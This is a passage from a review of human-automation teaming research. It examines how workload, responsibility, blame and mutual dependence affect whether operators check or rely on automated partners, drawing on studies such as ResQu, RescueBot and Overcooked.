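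By the hardest session, participants took about seven times as long as the robot to complete a step. Guo and colleagues suggest that people facing their own limitations were more willing to depend on the robot's steady performance. If so, this comparison with the robot explains the result better than a shortage of attention does. The extra load came from doing the same task under worse conditions, not from a second task. Within the hardest session, though, the people whose reported load had risen most tended to gain the least trust.

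Nobody knows whether the change lasted, because participants answered the questions straight after each session and the researchers did not test them again. The paper also reports 54 participants, but the average ratings in its appendix are consistently multiples of one eleventh, such as 5.0909 and 4.8182. Whole-number ratings from 11 people could produce these averages, but ratings from 54 people could not. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the experiment is weak evidence even for a temporary effect.

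### Why busy operators may keep control

*The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding* (Lehman, 2019) describes an experiment in which 61 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while they searched pictures of terrain for a tank. They had 15 seconds for each picture, and an aid recommended "Tank Present" or "Tank Absent". Students could answer for themselves or press "Delegate Task", which left that picture and the rest of a block of five to the aid. The aid was right 60% of the time for about half the students and 90% of the time for the others.

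Of the 61 students, 35 never delegated. Twenty-two of them ran out of time on at least one picture, and 14 did so more than once. Students with the 90% aid trusted it more than those with the 60% aid trusted theirs (9.5 versus 6.9 on a 12-point scale), but they were not significantly more likely to hand over the search. Across both groups, students spotted tanks with a little under 80% accuracy. Those with the 90% aid could probably have found more tanks by delegating, and would have had more attention left for the joystick. It was sensible for those with the 60% aid to keep control.

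Their comments afterwards help explain the reluctance. One student never delegated because "it felt like giving up". Another objected that if lives were at risk, a computer with a 10% chance of failing would kill 10% of the people it was meant to protect. No lives were at risk in the laboratory, but anyone who considers errors that serious will find checking worthwhile at almost any error rate. A few students thought they were more accurate than the aid, as one would expect from Lee and Moray's finding.

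Students could keep control and still use the machine's advice. Thirty-two said they had used the aid's recommendations, and one reported trusting it more in the moment because they could not give the task their full attention. Trust correlated with how often students agreed with the aid (*r* = 0.60), but not significantly with how often they delegated (*r* = 0.14). Busy people may therefore rely on a machine's advice while still insisting on making the decision. Measuring only how often these students delegated would make it seem that they hardly relied on the aid.

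Lehman gave everyone the same workload, so the experiment cannot show whether busier people delegate more, only that a demanding pair of tasks is not enough to make people hand one over. It may matter that the students began each block in control of the search. Parasuraman and Riley observed that operators tend to keep control when they have it and to leave it with the automation once they have handed it over. In co-reliance the machine has its part of the job from the start, so the same tendency could favour reliance. The students' reluctance is therefore a bigger problem for designs in which a busy operator has to decide to hand something over.

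The US Army's aviators were more willing to engage the automation, but their workload only partly explains when they used it. In the experiment by Ranes and colleagues, the average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt to engage the automation and 15.9 when they ignored one. The prompts appeared only when an aviator's performance had dropped, so these aviators were already struggling. Changing the order of easy and hard periods within a trial had no significant effect on how long they used the automation.

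Without a prompt, the aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continuous attention, so automating them frees more attention than automating a task where the aviator waits for something to happen. This fits the first premise, because it suggests that people hand over the work that interferes most with their other tasks. Aviators also tended to keep the automation on longer when they engaged it on their own than when they engaged it in response to a prompt.

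In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues studied this element of choice more closely. They gave 24 Army aviators the same kind of tasks and varied whether the aviators or the system decided when to engage the automation. When the aviators decided, their reliance was better calibrated and they spent less time watching a task while it was automated. This complicates the case for co-reliance, where the designer often decides in advance what the machine will do. Operators who had no say in the division of work may keep monitoring the machine even when they are busy with their own tasks.

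The same experiment included displays that showed what the automation was doing and why. These gave the aviators information relevant to checking the automation, but they also increased workload and made the aviators less efficient at handling several tasks. A busy operator has little attention to spare for reading explanations.

Researchers disagree on whether heavy workload raises or lowers trust. *Trust and Cognitive Load During Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) cites a study by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper in which people trusted automation less when their workload was high, because they preferred to do the work by hand. Guo and colleagues cite a study in which most people were happy to give up control of an autonomous car in fairly simple conditions but wanted to keep it in complex ones.

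One possible reason is that the conditions that make an operator busy often make the machine's job harder too. In the hypothetical example, an operator with a parallel task should not check the machine when its error rate is 5%. If heavy traffic doubled that rate to 10%, a check would gain 1.6 points and still lose only 1.2, so the operator should start checking just as their own work became more demanding. This conflict could easily arise on the surveillance flight. The analyst has the most ships to classify where the coast is most crowded, and if many of those ships are armed, checking the route also matters most there.

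## What happens to responsibility when a task is shared

An analyst on a crowded coast may have good reason to check the route but might still not do so if they think it is someone else's job. The second premise of the argument for co-reliance is that operators who are responsible for one part of a task, and see the machine as responsible for the rest, will leave the rest to the machine. Research on groups gives this some support. In experiments with machines, though, people's sense of responsibility can change while they rely on the machine just as much, and people who are held accountable for the whole result tend to check more.

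### Three senses of responsibility

Felt responsibility is how far an operator believes the task or outcome is theirs to look after. It differs from role responsibility, which is their assigned duty, and causal responsibility, which is their actual influence on the outcome. For example, an analyst could have full role responsibility for an aircraft's safety but feel only partly responsible for it, and have no causal responsibility for the route because they never change a waypoint.

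A role can also bring accountability. *Check the box!*, a study of hiring with AI advice, defines accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's decisions. The study links responsibility more closely to the duty to complete a task, which people can also take on unasked.

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* gives several reasons why an operator's causal responsibility may not match their role. The organisation may not give the operator enough authority to do what it expects of them. The machine may be too opaque to control, even for someone with the authority to do so. An operator who is free to override every decision may still hardly affect the outcomes, for example because the machine is nearly always right.

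Sharing a task with an autonomous system could make operators feel less responsible for the system's part and therefore check it less. But operators who feel less responsible may still check the system if they distrust it.

### Measuring causal responsibility

The ResQu model calculates causal responsibility from uncertainty. Imagine an observer who sees the machine's recommendations and tries to predict the outcomes. If the observer can predict every outcome, the person working with the machine has added nothing of their own. If the recommendations are no help at all, the person has determined everything. The measure is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's part, as a share of all the uncertainty in the outcome:

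causal responsibility = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*Z* is the outcome and *Y* is the machine's recommendation. *H* stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* over all the possible results. If the person has the final word, the outcome is simply their choice, *X*, and the formula becomes:

causal responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*) = [*H*(*X*, *Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

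Suppose a machine recommends accepting half of all items and rejecting the other half, and an inspector follows each kind of recommendation 80% of the time. The inspector also accepts half the items, so the uncertainty about the inspector's decision, *H*(*X*), is 1 bit. Knowing the recommendation reduces this uncertainty to −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or 0.72 bits. Dividing by *H*(*X*) gives the inspector's share of responsibility, 0.72.

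| Recommendations followed | Inspector's causal responsibility |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 100% | 0 |

An inspector who relies more on the machine has less causal responsibility, whatever their formal role. The same is true of the operator in the model's main example, a weapon that selects its own targets. The operator's calculated responsibility is the same whether they must authorise each attack or can only veto it, as long as they would make the same choices either way. A rule that keeps a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human has much influence.

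The measure has some odd properties. An inspector who always did the opposite of the machine's recommendation would also score zero, because the recommendations would still predict every choice. Someone who could do the whole job well alone gets a lower score for working with an equally good machine, since the two will mostly agree. The model also assumes that the person, the machine and their surroundings stay the same, which is not true of an operator who is still learning.

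In co-reliance, an operator's share of causal responsibility depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose a surveillance mission succeeds only if the aircraft gets through unharmed and the analyst identifies the ships correctly. The aircraft gets through 90% of the time, and the analyst is correct 80% of the time. If the two are independent, the mission succeeds 72% of the time, and the uncertainty in its success is 0.855 bits. An observer who knows whether the aircraft got through still has, on average, 0.9 × 0.722 = 0.650 bits of uncertainty. An analyst who never touches the route has no causal responsibility for it, but their share of responsibility for the mission's outcome is 0.650 / 0.855, or 0.76. An operator with a parallel task can therefore have a large influence on the result even when they rely on the machine completely for its part.

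The formula defines causal responsibility so that it falls as a person follows the machine more closely. Finding that people with little causal responsibility rely heavily on the machine therefore doesn't show that low responsibility causes reliance. To test whether it does, researchers have to change people's roles or feelings of responsibility first, then see whether they check the machine less.

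### How responsible people feel

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the model's predictions with what people did and felt. Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. They saw one rectangle at a time and had to decide whether it came from a group of mostly longer rectangles, which stood for defective items, or a group of mostly shorter ones. A red or green square showed a classification system's verdict. For half the students, the two groups overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart. Every student worked with two systems, one that was right 69% of the time and another that was right 87%.

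The table compares the share of causal responsibility students actually took with the share they would have had if they had made the best use of both sources of information. The last column shows how responsible they felt, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student's own ability | System's accuracy | Best share | Actual share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
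| Good | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students with poor ability took on far too much responsibility when they had the better system. They would have detected defects more accurately if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the system's coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute the excess responsibility to students overestimating their ability relative to the system's.

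In a second experiment, 30 students who were poor at telling defective items from intact ones used two systems that were equally good at it. One system flagged about 80% of items as defective, though only about half of those were. The students' share of the responsibility was 85% with that system and 43% with the other. A system whose designers fear misses much more than its users do can thus leave most of the deciding to the users.

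Across the six conditions in the two experiments, average felt responsibility closely followed the average share that students took (*r* = 0.94). However, the questions used to measure felt responsibility were mostly about behaviour. They asked whether students had used the system's indications, had relied on them more than on their own judgement, and could have done as well without them. The correlation therefore may not show a link between feeling and behaviour, because a student could truthfully report relying on the system and still feel that any mistake would be their fault.

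Another question, closer to a sense of duty, was whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when using the system. In the first experiment, the average answer was 5.9 out of 7 for the less accurate system. For the more accurate system, it was 5.0 among students with good ability and 4.3 among those with poor ability. Even students who should have left almost everything to the system leaned slightly towards agreeing that the human was responsible.

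Students' sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much of the task they did. A capable system can make people feel less responsible and rely on it more, without the feeling causing the reliance. The experiments cannot show whether the feeling caused the reliance, because they varied the system's quality but not the students' role.

### A co-worker called Chip

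Hinds, Roberts and Jones varied people's roles in *Whose Job Is It Anyway*, the sorting experiment mentioned earlier. Each of 292 students collected parts in a mock depot with a co-worker called Chip. The student had the list of parts and took them out of the drawers, while Chip knew where everything was and carried the bins. Neither could do the job alone, which makes this close to co-reliance. Chip was either a man or a robot that the same man secretly operated from the next room. The robot wore either a metallic box or a face, hair and a baseball cap. The written instructions called Chip the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate.

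The researchers planted five problems in the task, such as a drawer with too few parts of the right colour, and counted how often students failed to consult Chip about them to produce a reliance score out of 5. Afterwards, students rated how responsible they felt for the task from 1 to 7.

| Robot's appearance or rank | Reliance | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike | 4.60 | 4.64 |
| Machinelike | 4.42 | 5.02 |
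| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 |
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 |

Students felt significantly less responsible with the humanlike robot than with the machinelike one, but did not rely on it significantly more. The robot's rank did not significantly affect either score. Students who worked with a machinelike subordinate felt most responsible, with a score of 5.24. Across the experiment, reliance and felt responsibility were almost uncorrelated (*r* = −0.06).

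This is the most direct evidence against the premise, because felt responsibility fell and reliance did not clearly rise. But it was a fairly weak test, because students already scored close to the maximum for reliance, leaving little room for an increase, and mistakes had no serious consequences. Students also showed reliance by asking the robot, Chip, for advice, whereas an operator in co-reliance mostly shows it by not checking. A student could choose not to ask because they felt little responsibility for the task.

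### Leaving it to the others

The best support for the premise comes from social loafing, the tendency of people to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people in groups of three thought of 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone. The groups also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. Diffusion of responsibility is the related idea that people feel less responsible for a task they share. According to *Check the box!*, this also happens when people share a task with an automated system. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that computer systems may weaken their users' sense of moral agency and responsibility.

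Skitka tested 80 students in a simple flight simulation. They steered, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events but failed to announce six out of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" missed more of these events (*r* = 0.44) and were more likely to follow the aid when it was wrong (*r* = 0.66).

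The correlations fit the premise, but they come from 39 people who answered the questions after the flights. Someone who had relied on the aid may simply have described that reliance as off-loading responsibility. Students who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more errors, so trust could explain the pattern too. Despite the missed events, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7 without it.

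If people leave work to a machine because they share it, adding a second person might worsen the problem or might help catch errors. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, all of whom had the aid. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons while the co-pilot did multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Both were responsible for monitoring the flight. The pairs did not make significantly fewer errors than the people working alone, but there is no sign that they did worse.

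*Always in (partner) action?* (Stasch, Mack and Hilla, 2025) found that a second person improved performance on some tasks. It analysed data from 38 people, nearly all officer cadets, who did four flight tasks alone and then in pairs. Both partners steered with the joystick, but only one could press the buttons for the gauges, radio and fuel. The other could help with these only by talking. When the instructions gave all four tasks equal weight, the pairs steered better than individuals. When the instructions put steering first, the pairs steered no better, and perhaps slightly worse, but they missed fewer gauge and radio events and managed the fuel better.

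Stasch and colleagues conclude that the best way to assign responsibility depends on what the main operator is concentrating on. If that person is focused on steering, the second operator should have no responsibility for steering and should take over the fuel. Both should be responsible for the gauges and the radio, where events need a quick response. When the main operator is dividing their attention, the second should help to steer.

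These recommendations go beyond the experiment's evidence. Stasch and colleagues never compared giving a task to one partner with giving it to both, and everyone flew alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Both partners were also human. Unlike Skitka's pairs, the cadets had no automated aid, and a second person may add less when both people can assume that a machine is already monitoring the task.

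### When responsibility makes people check

Responsibility can also reduce reliance, which is the main objection to the premise. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people check automation more when they are held accountable for their performance. If a parallel task makes operators feel responsible for the shared result, they may also start checking the machine's part.

*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found a similar effect among 52 students who identified targets in a simulated battle, using an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, except when the researchers held them accountable. Accountable students presumably followed the aid less blindly.

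In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors. This suggests that feeling responsible matters more than being formally assigned responsibility, at least among professionals who already have a strong sense of duty. However, the pilots were not randomly assigned to feel accountable, and careful people may be more likely both to feel that way and to double-check.

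Telling people to check an automated aid also has a limited effect. Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's directives and others that they must. Out of six wrong directives, the first group followed an average of 3.84 and the second 3.31, which was not a significant difference. A group that also learned about the typical errors people make with automated aids followed only 2.59. None of this training significantly reduced the number of events that students missed because the aid was silent. These misses are the errors most relevant to co-reliance, where a machine doing its own part may give no sign that anything is wrong.

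What operators are assigned to answer for therefore seems to matter more than whether they have their own task. On the surveillance flight, a captain could tell the analyst, "You answer for the ships, and the engineers who look after the automated pilot answer for the route." This should make the analyst more willing to leave the route alone, particularly because it names people who can answer for it. If the captain instead says, "You answer for the mission," a damaged aircraft is also the analyst's failure, so the analyst has more reason to check the route, even though checking takes time away from the ships.

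The effects of a vague assignment are harder to predict. If the captain tells the analyst and a colleague that they are both responsible for watching the route, each may check it, or each may leave it to the other or to the machine. Skitka's results with pairs suggest that a shared duty to monitor is not enough to prevent errors.

Even an analyst with a narrow assignment needs the aircraft to reach the ships, and so has their own reason to care whether the machine succeeds. The size of the effect in co-reliance is unknown, because none of these experiments gave people the same parallel task and varied only whether they were accountable for their part or for the whole result.

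### Who gets the blame

Operators may also think about what will happen to them if the machine fails. If they expect others to blame the machine, they can more easily leave its part of the task unchecked. Researchers usually ask people to assign blame after a failure, which shows what blame operators might expect but not whether they check the machine less.

People can blame a machine more without relying on it more. In the parts depot study, students blamed robot supervisors more (3.83 out of 7) than robot peers (3.07) or subordinates (3.13). They also gave the supervisors less credit and did not rely on them more.

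In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people played a game in which they guided aircraft past a danger zone. An artificial teammate suggested routes, and its picture showed one, two or three stars for its rank. All the teammates had the same error rates. Participants blamed the humanlike teammate more when it had three stars than when it had one, but they were less likely to accept the three-star teammate's suggestions. Some explained that they had expected more of a three-star agent. The effect of rank is doubtful, however, because participants did not see the higher-ranked teammates as more of a leader.

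When a human and an AI fail together, people may blame the human more than they would in an all-human team. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. One member was human, and the other was either an AI or a second human. The descriptions did not reveal which member had caused the mistake.

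Participants held a person more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was another human, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. This happened even when they imagined being that person. In the first study, for example, participants gave themselves an average of 47.8 points with an AI teammate and 40.8 with a human one. One might have expected them to blame the AI, since people often distrust algorithms and tend to shift blame away from themselves.

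Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits that people had set, so they saw the human as having the real discretion. Neither how much of a mind participants thought the AI had nor a threat to their self-worth explained the result.

This is a problem for the premise, which requires operators to see the machine as responsible for its part. If they see it as a constrained tool, they could feel more responsible when sharing a task with it than when sharing one with a colleague. However, participants were imagining an office mistake and had no work of their own to do. The mistakes also came from joint decisions about loans, whereas in co-reliance each party has a separate part, so it may be much clearer whose part failed.

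People may be blamed for a failure even when there were clear limits on what they could have done. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* had people rate how responsible a driver, an automated car and its manufacturer were for an accident, and found that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably have avoided. The ResQu paper uses the term "moral crumple zones" for operators who take the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails, even though they had little control over it. An analyst who expects to be blamed after a damaged flight has a reason to watch the route, even if the captain has said that it is not their job.

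## Whether depending on each other builds trust

People who get through a difficult job together often trust each other more afterwards. The third premise of the argument for co-reliance is that mutual dependence also builds trust in a machine, and that operators then leave more of the work to it. But people may also use a machine they do not trust if they have no better option. Verhagen and colleagues varied dependence directly in two experiments with a virtual rescue robot, and neither showed that it raised trust.

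### When depending on a partner pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others do, defines a situation of trust by its payoffs. Depending on a partner must leave a person better off than working alone if the partner does its part, and worse off if it does not. Theorists call the first condition improvement, which gives the person a reason to depend on the partner, and the second exposure, which makes doing so a risk.

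Suppose the analyst on a surveillance flight can leave the route to the automated pilot and concentrate on the ships, or plot the route as well and classify fewer ships. The mission then scores:

| | Machine does its part | Machine fails |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst relies on the machine | 10 | 0 |
| Analyst works alone | 6 | 6 |

Working together beats working alone only if the machine flies safely and the analyst uses the time to classify ships. If *q* is how likely the analyst thinks it is that the machine will do its part, relying scores 10*q* on average and working alone scores 6. Relying is therefore the better choice when *q* is above 60%. More generally, it is better when *q* is above

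*q*\* = (*A* − *F*) / (*G* − *F*)

where *G* is the score from relying on a machine that does its part, *F* is the score from relying on one that fails, and *A* is the score from working alone.

Dependence can change this threshold in either direction:

| Situation | *G* | *F* | *A* | Belief needed to rely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| Working alone is harder | 10 | 0 | 2 | 20% |
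| A failure does more damage | 10 | −10 | 6 | 80% |
| Both | 10 | −10 | 2 | 60% |

An analyst who gives the machine a 50% chance of success should rely on it in only one of the four cases, where working alone is harder but a failure does no extra damage. If a failure also does more damage, the two changes cancel out and the threshold for relying on the machine returns to 60%. A parallel task could easily cause both changes, because the analyst has less time to plot a route and could lose their own work if the aircraft is hit.

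None of these changes gives the analyst a reason to trust the machine more. Dependence can increase reliance by raising *q*, as in the third premise, or by lowering *q*\*, which requires no trust. In the extreme case, an analyst who cannot plot a route scores nothing by working alone, so the threshold falls to zero and the analyst should use the machine however little they expect of it.

### Expecting and committing

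The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed interdependence theory, which divides a payoff table according to who controls the outcome. In the original example, the mission scores an average of 5 across the machine's two results when the analyst relies on it and 6 when the analyst works alone, so the analyst's choice makes a difference of 1 point. Across the analyst's two choices, the mission scores an average of 8 when the machine does its part and 3 when the machine fails, a difference of 5 points. The outcome therefore depends mostly on the machine, even though the analyst decides whether to rely on it.

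Kelley and Thibaut also proposed that people judge a relationship against the best alternative to it. Expecting a partner to perform is therefore different from committing to depend on it. The expectation is the analyst's estimate of *q*, while commitment is a willingness to give up the alternatives, which affects the threshold *q* has to clear. If a skilled navigator joined the crew and raised the score for managing without the machine from 6 to 8, the threshold would rise to 80%. An analyst who estimated *q* at 70% would then stop relying on the machine, despite being as confident in it as before.

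An analyst who leaves route planning to the machine for months may lose the skill to plot a route. Their score from working alone would then fall, so they would need less trust in the machine to rely on it. They would keep relying on it even if their opinion of it got worse, which from the outside would look much like growing trust.

The premise is also that being needed by a partner is a reason to trust them. This makes sense between people. Many game theorists require that the partner in a trust game be tempted to let the other person down, and a partner who will need that person's help later has less to gain by doing so. An automated pilot mostly fails for other reasons, such as miscalculating a distance, and the mission's need for the analyst's classifications does not make the pilot's calculations more accurate. Being needed by a machine is a sound reason to trust it only if the machine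 can respond to the operator's needs.

### Four kinds of dependence in one game

The 2024 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues comes closer than the other to testing the premise. Eighty people, 20 in each of four groups, had ten minutes to find eight injured victims and carry them to a drop zone with the help of RescueBot. Each group played one of the four versions of the game described earlier. Complete and complementary independence had no joint actions, while one of the other two versions made them optional and the other required them. Only the complementary version counts as co-reliance. Critically injured victims were worth six points and mildly injured ones three, for a maximum of 36.

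To see how trust would respond to a failure, the researchers made heavy rain fall after two, four and six minutes. Anyone caught outside lost ten points and could not move until it stopped. Before each downpour, RescueBot advised participants either to take shelter or to carry on. Its advice was correct the first and third times. The second time, it forecast light rain and told participants to carry on, then apologised when the rain was heavy. After each downpour, participants rated their trust in RescueBot on an eight-item questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5.

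| Group | After good advice | After bad advice | After good advice again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete independence | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 |
| Complementary independence | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 |
| Optional interdependence | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 |
| Required interdependence | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 |

Trust did not differ significantly between the groups at any point, so the experiment does not support the idea that more dependence means more trust. The groups did differ in how trust changed over time. The bad advice reduced it by about 0.6 points in the two groups without joint actions and by about 1.1 in the two groups with them. After the third downpour, trust was still significantly below its starting level in the groups with joint actions, but not in the others.

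Acting jointly with the robot seems to have affected trust more than needing its help did. Participants with optional interdependence could have done the whole job by themselves, yet their trust fell almost as far as that of participants who could do nothing alone. In complementary independence, people could not finish without the robot, but their trust changed much as it did in complete independence. This is a problem for the case for co-reliance, which usually gives the operator and the machine separate jobs.

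Verhagen and colleagues interpret the larger swings as better calibration. They were testing Johnson and Bradshaw's claim that interdependence helps people judge how trustworthy a machine is. RescueBot's record was 100% after one piece of advice, 50% after two and 67% after three. Participants' trust correlated with this record in every group, but more strongly with joint actions (0.60 for optional and 0.69 for required interdependence) than without them (0.42 and 0.40).

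This is weaker support than it seems. The researchers did not test whether the correlations differed. Everyone saw the same record, so the correlation mainly shows how closely trust fell and recovered with it, which the table already shows. It also does not show that anyone's trust was at the right level. A person whose trust moved from 5 to 3 to 4 would have the same rank correlation as one whose trust moved from 3 to 1 to 2, although at most one of them could have the right level of trust in the same robot.

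The experiment also measured reliance by whether participants followed the advice about the rain. This is closer to what Meyer calls compliance, and the advice was unrelated to the rescue work for which participants depended on the robot. The published averages imply that participants followed 41 of 60 pieces of advice with complete independence, 47 with complementary independence, 45 with optional interdependence and 53 with required interdependence. The direction fits the premise, but the differences were not significant and could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.15). If the effect is real, much of it is over-reliance, because half of the gap between complete independence and required interdependence came from bad advice, which 12 of 20 people followed in the first group and 18 of 20 in the second.

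Two years later, Verhagen (2026) still described the calibration result as "first evidence" in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*. The experiment gave each person three questionnaires over a few minutes, so it shows how people react to one mistake and an apology. Trust between people who work together can take months to develop, and the experiment could not have detected such slow changes.

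### A robot that needs help

High interdependence reduced trust and reliance in a 2022 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues. In the experiment, 72 people each played two versions of a rescue game with a robot. In the low-interdependence version, the person and the robot each had four victims to rescue and a separate drop zone. In the high-interdependence version, they shared one drop zone and had to deliver all eight victims in a fixed order. The robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it asked the person to help.

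High interdependence also reduced team performance and raised the average workload rating from 34.5 to 39.4 out of 100. Reliance fell more (effect size 1.20) than trust (0.51). On this evidence, depending on each other would reduce trust rather than build it.

The comparison is not a fair test, however, because the robot was also less capable in the high-interdependence version. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the loss of trust, and that people might react differently if the dependence came from their own limitations. The weaker robot probably also distorted the measure of reliance, which was the percentage of victims that the participant found first but the robot rescued. With the weaker robot, a participant who found a critically injured adult had to carry the victim themselves, however much they trusted the robot. In the other version, the robot was assigned four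 victims, so a participant who found one of them could leave the rescue to it.

The researchers paused each game twice to ask where the robot was, what it was doing and which victims it had found. Participants answered more of these questions correctly when interdependence was high, which suggests that depending on the robot did not free their attention. The average rose from 47% to 71% with a robot that explained its actions, and from 18% to 56% with a silent one. Some of this increase may come from the questions, since three of the eight differed between versions, and two of those in the high-interdependence version asked about limitations that the robot had already revealed by asking for help. But it makes sense that people who need a partner's results would follow its progress more closely. They also had more to gain from doing so, as each additional percentage point of correct answers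 went with 0.27 points of team performance when interdependence was high and 0.10 when it was low. Trust did not significantly predict performance.

Dependence seems to have made these participants pay more attention to the robot and made that attention more useful. This should worry a designer who hopes that dependence will make operators check the machine less.

The experiment also compared four ways for the robot to communicate. It could ask only for essential help, also report what it was doing, also explain why, or adapt by mostly giving each explanation once and sending fewer messages when time was short. People trusted the last three versions about equally, and more than the one that only asked for help. Yet they left more victims for the adaptive robot to pick up than for the one that reported its actions without explaining them. One likely reason is that participants can learn from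 a message such as "moving to this area to pick up the girl" that nobody else needs to fetch her. Better coordination can therefore increase reliance without increasing trust.

### Generous and demanding partners

*Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) varied how readily an automated partner helped, whereas in the studies so far the robot's abilities determined its behaviour. Participants scheduled patients and staff in a simulated hospital while an automated agent ran a neighbouring one. Every patient needed a nurse and either a doctor or a surgeon. Each hospital had six rooms but started with only three nurses, so a scheduler could fill every room only by borrowing all the other hospital's nurses. One hospital was quiet when the other was busy, which made sharing the obvious solution, but participants did not know this in advance. They were told to treat as many patients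 as possible.

In the first two experiments, with 36 people each, schedulers had to request staff from each other. A cooperative agent agreed to between 50% and 100% of requests, depending on how many patients it had waiting, and asked only for staff the participant had available. A less cooperative agent agreed to between 0% and 50% and asked whenever it was short of staff. Every participant worked with both agents.

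People lent more to the cooperative agent. In the experiment that began with a quiet period, they agreed to 36% of its valid requests and 23% of the less cooperative agent's, and the two hospitals together treated more patients. But people returned about 19% fewer staff than they received from the cooperative agent, and about 10% more than they received from the less cooperative one.

Chiou treats lending as a sign of trust, since participants risked not getting the staff back when they needed them. But she did not measure trust in the agent, and the lending has simpler explanations. Participants could have lent nurses because they were idle. The cooperative agent also supplied more staff, so its partners had more to lend. The other agent made more requests, each of which blocked the participant's controls until they answered.

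Even so, the comparison is useful because participants depended on both agents for the same thing, under the same rules. Their behaviour changed because of how the agent treated them. If dependence builds trust, it may do so only by giving the partner chances to show that it can be trusted, and a partner that fails to show this will probably lose trust instead.

Participants were also slow to ask for help when they depended on the agent most. In the experiment that began with a busy period, they needed the agent's staff from early on, but their requests did not peak until the busy period was ending. By then patients had built up, and the agent was about to need the staff itself. Chiou attributes the delay to cognitive tunnelling, in which people under pressure narrow their attention to the task in front of them. Participants still answered the agent's requests, so they had not become unwilling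 to cooperate. An operator absorbed in a parallel task may likewise fail to use a partner they need, even when they have no reason to distrust it.

In a further experiment, 50 people could give staff but not request them. Research on exchanges between people suggests that giving without a guarantee of return builds more trust than negotiating, because the giver takes a greater risk. Staff moved between the hospitals more freely in this experiment, and joint scores were higher than in the comparable earlier one. But Chiou had also improved the interface, so the rule for exchanging staff may not account for all the gain. Participants gave more timely help to the cooperative agent, but the joint score did not depend on which agent they had.

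Participants in this experiment also answered questionnaires about how trusting they were in general and how interdependent they thought the task was. Neither measure explained a significant part of the results. Since everyone did the same interdependent task, their answers may have varied too little to reveal an effect. But there is no sign that people who felt more dependent on the agent cooperated with it more.

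### Partners that ignore an invitation

An operator and a machine can depend on each other only if the machine works with the operator, and a machine can perform well without doing that. *Who is Helping Whom?* compared two kitchens in the game Overcooked. In one, neither player could make soup alone, so they had to cooperate. In the other, cooperation was optional, and a player could do all the cooking or pass onions across a counter for the other to put in the pot. People played in both kitchens with four AI agents, each trained by a different method to work with unfamiliar partners.

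The researchers counted "constructive" interdependencies, in which one player's action enabled an action by the other that contributed to a finished soup. Passing onions back and forth did not count. Where cooperation was required, teams with more of these interdependencies scored higher (*r* = 0.81). This is expected, because these teams cannot deliver a soup without them. Where cooperation was optional, the correlation was only 0.19.

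The difference probably comes from the agents' training, which rewarded them for delivering soup regardless of how they did it. An agent that can cook alone has little reason to learn to use an onion that someone else has left on the counter. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, the agents did not take up 70% to 98% of the openings that people gave them, compared with 37% to 41% in the kitchen where it was required. Not every onion left on a counter is meant for a partner, but the gap between the kitchens is large.

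Teams can earn the same score even when their members depend on each other to very different degrees. In the optional kitchen, two of the agents each scored 120 when paired with a copy of themselves, but one pair averaged 10.2 constructive interdependencies and the other 1.8. In preliminary experiments, the researchers added a reward for constructive interdependence to the training. The agents then formed more of them, and their task scores stayed about the same. Machines can therefore learn to cooperate more, but designers have to reward cooperation explicitly.

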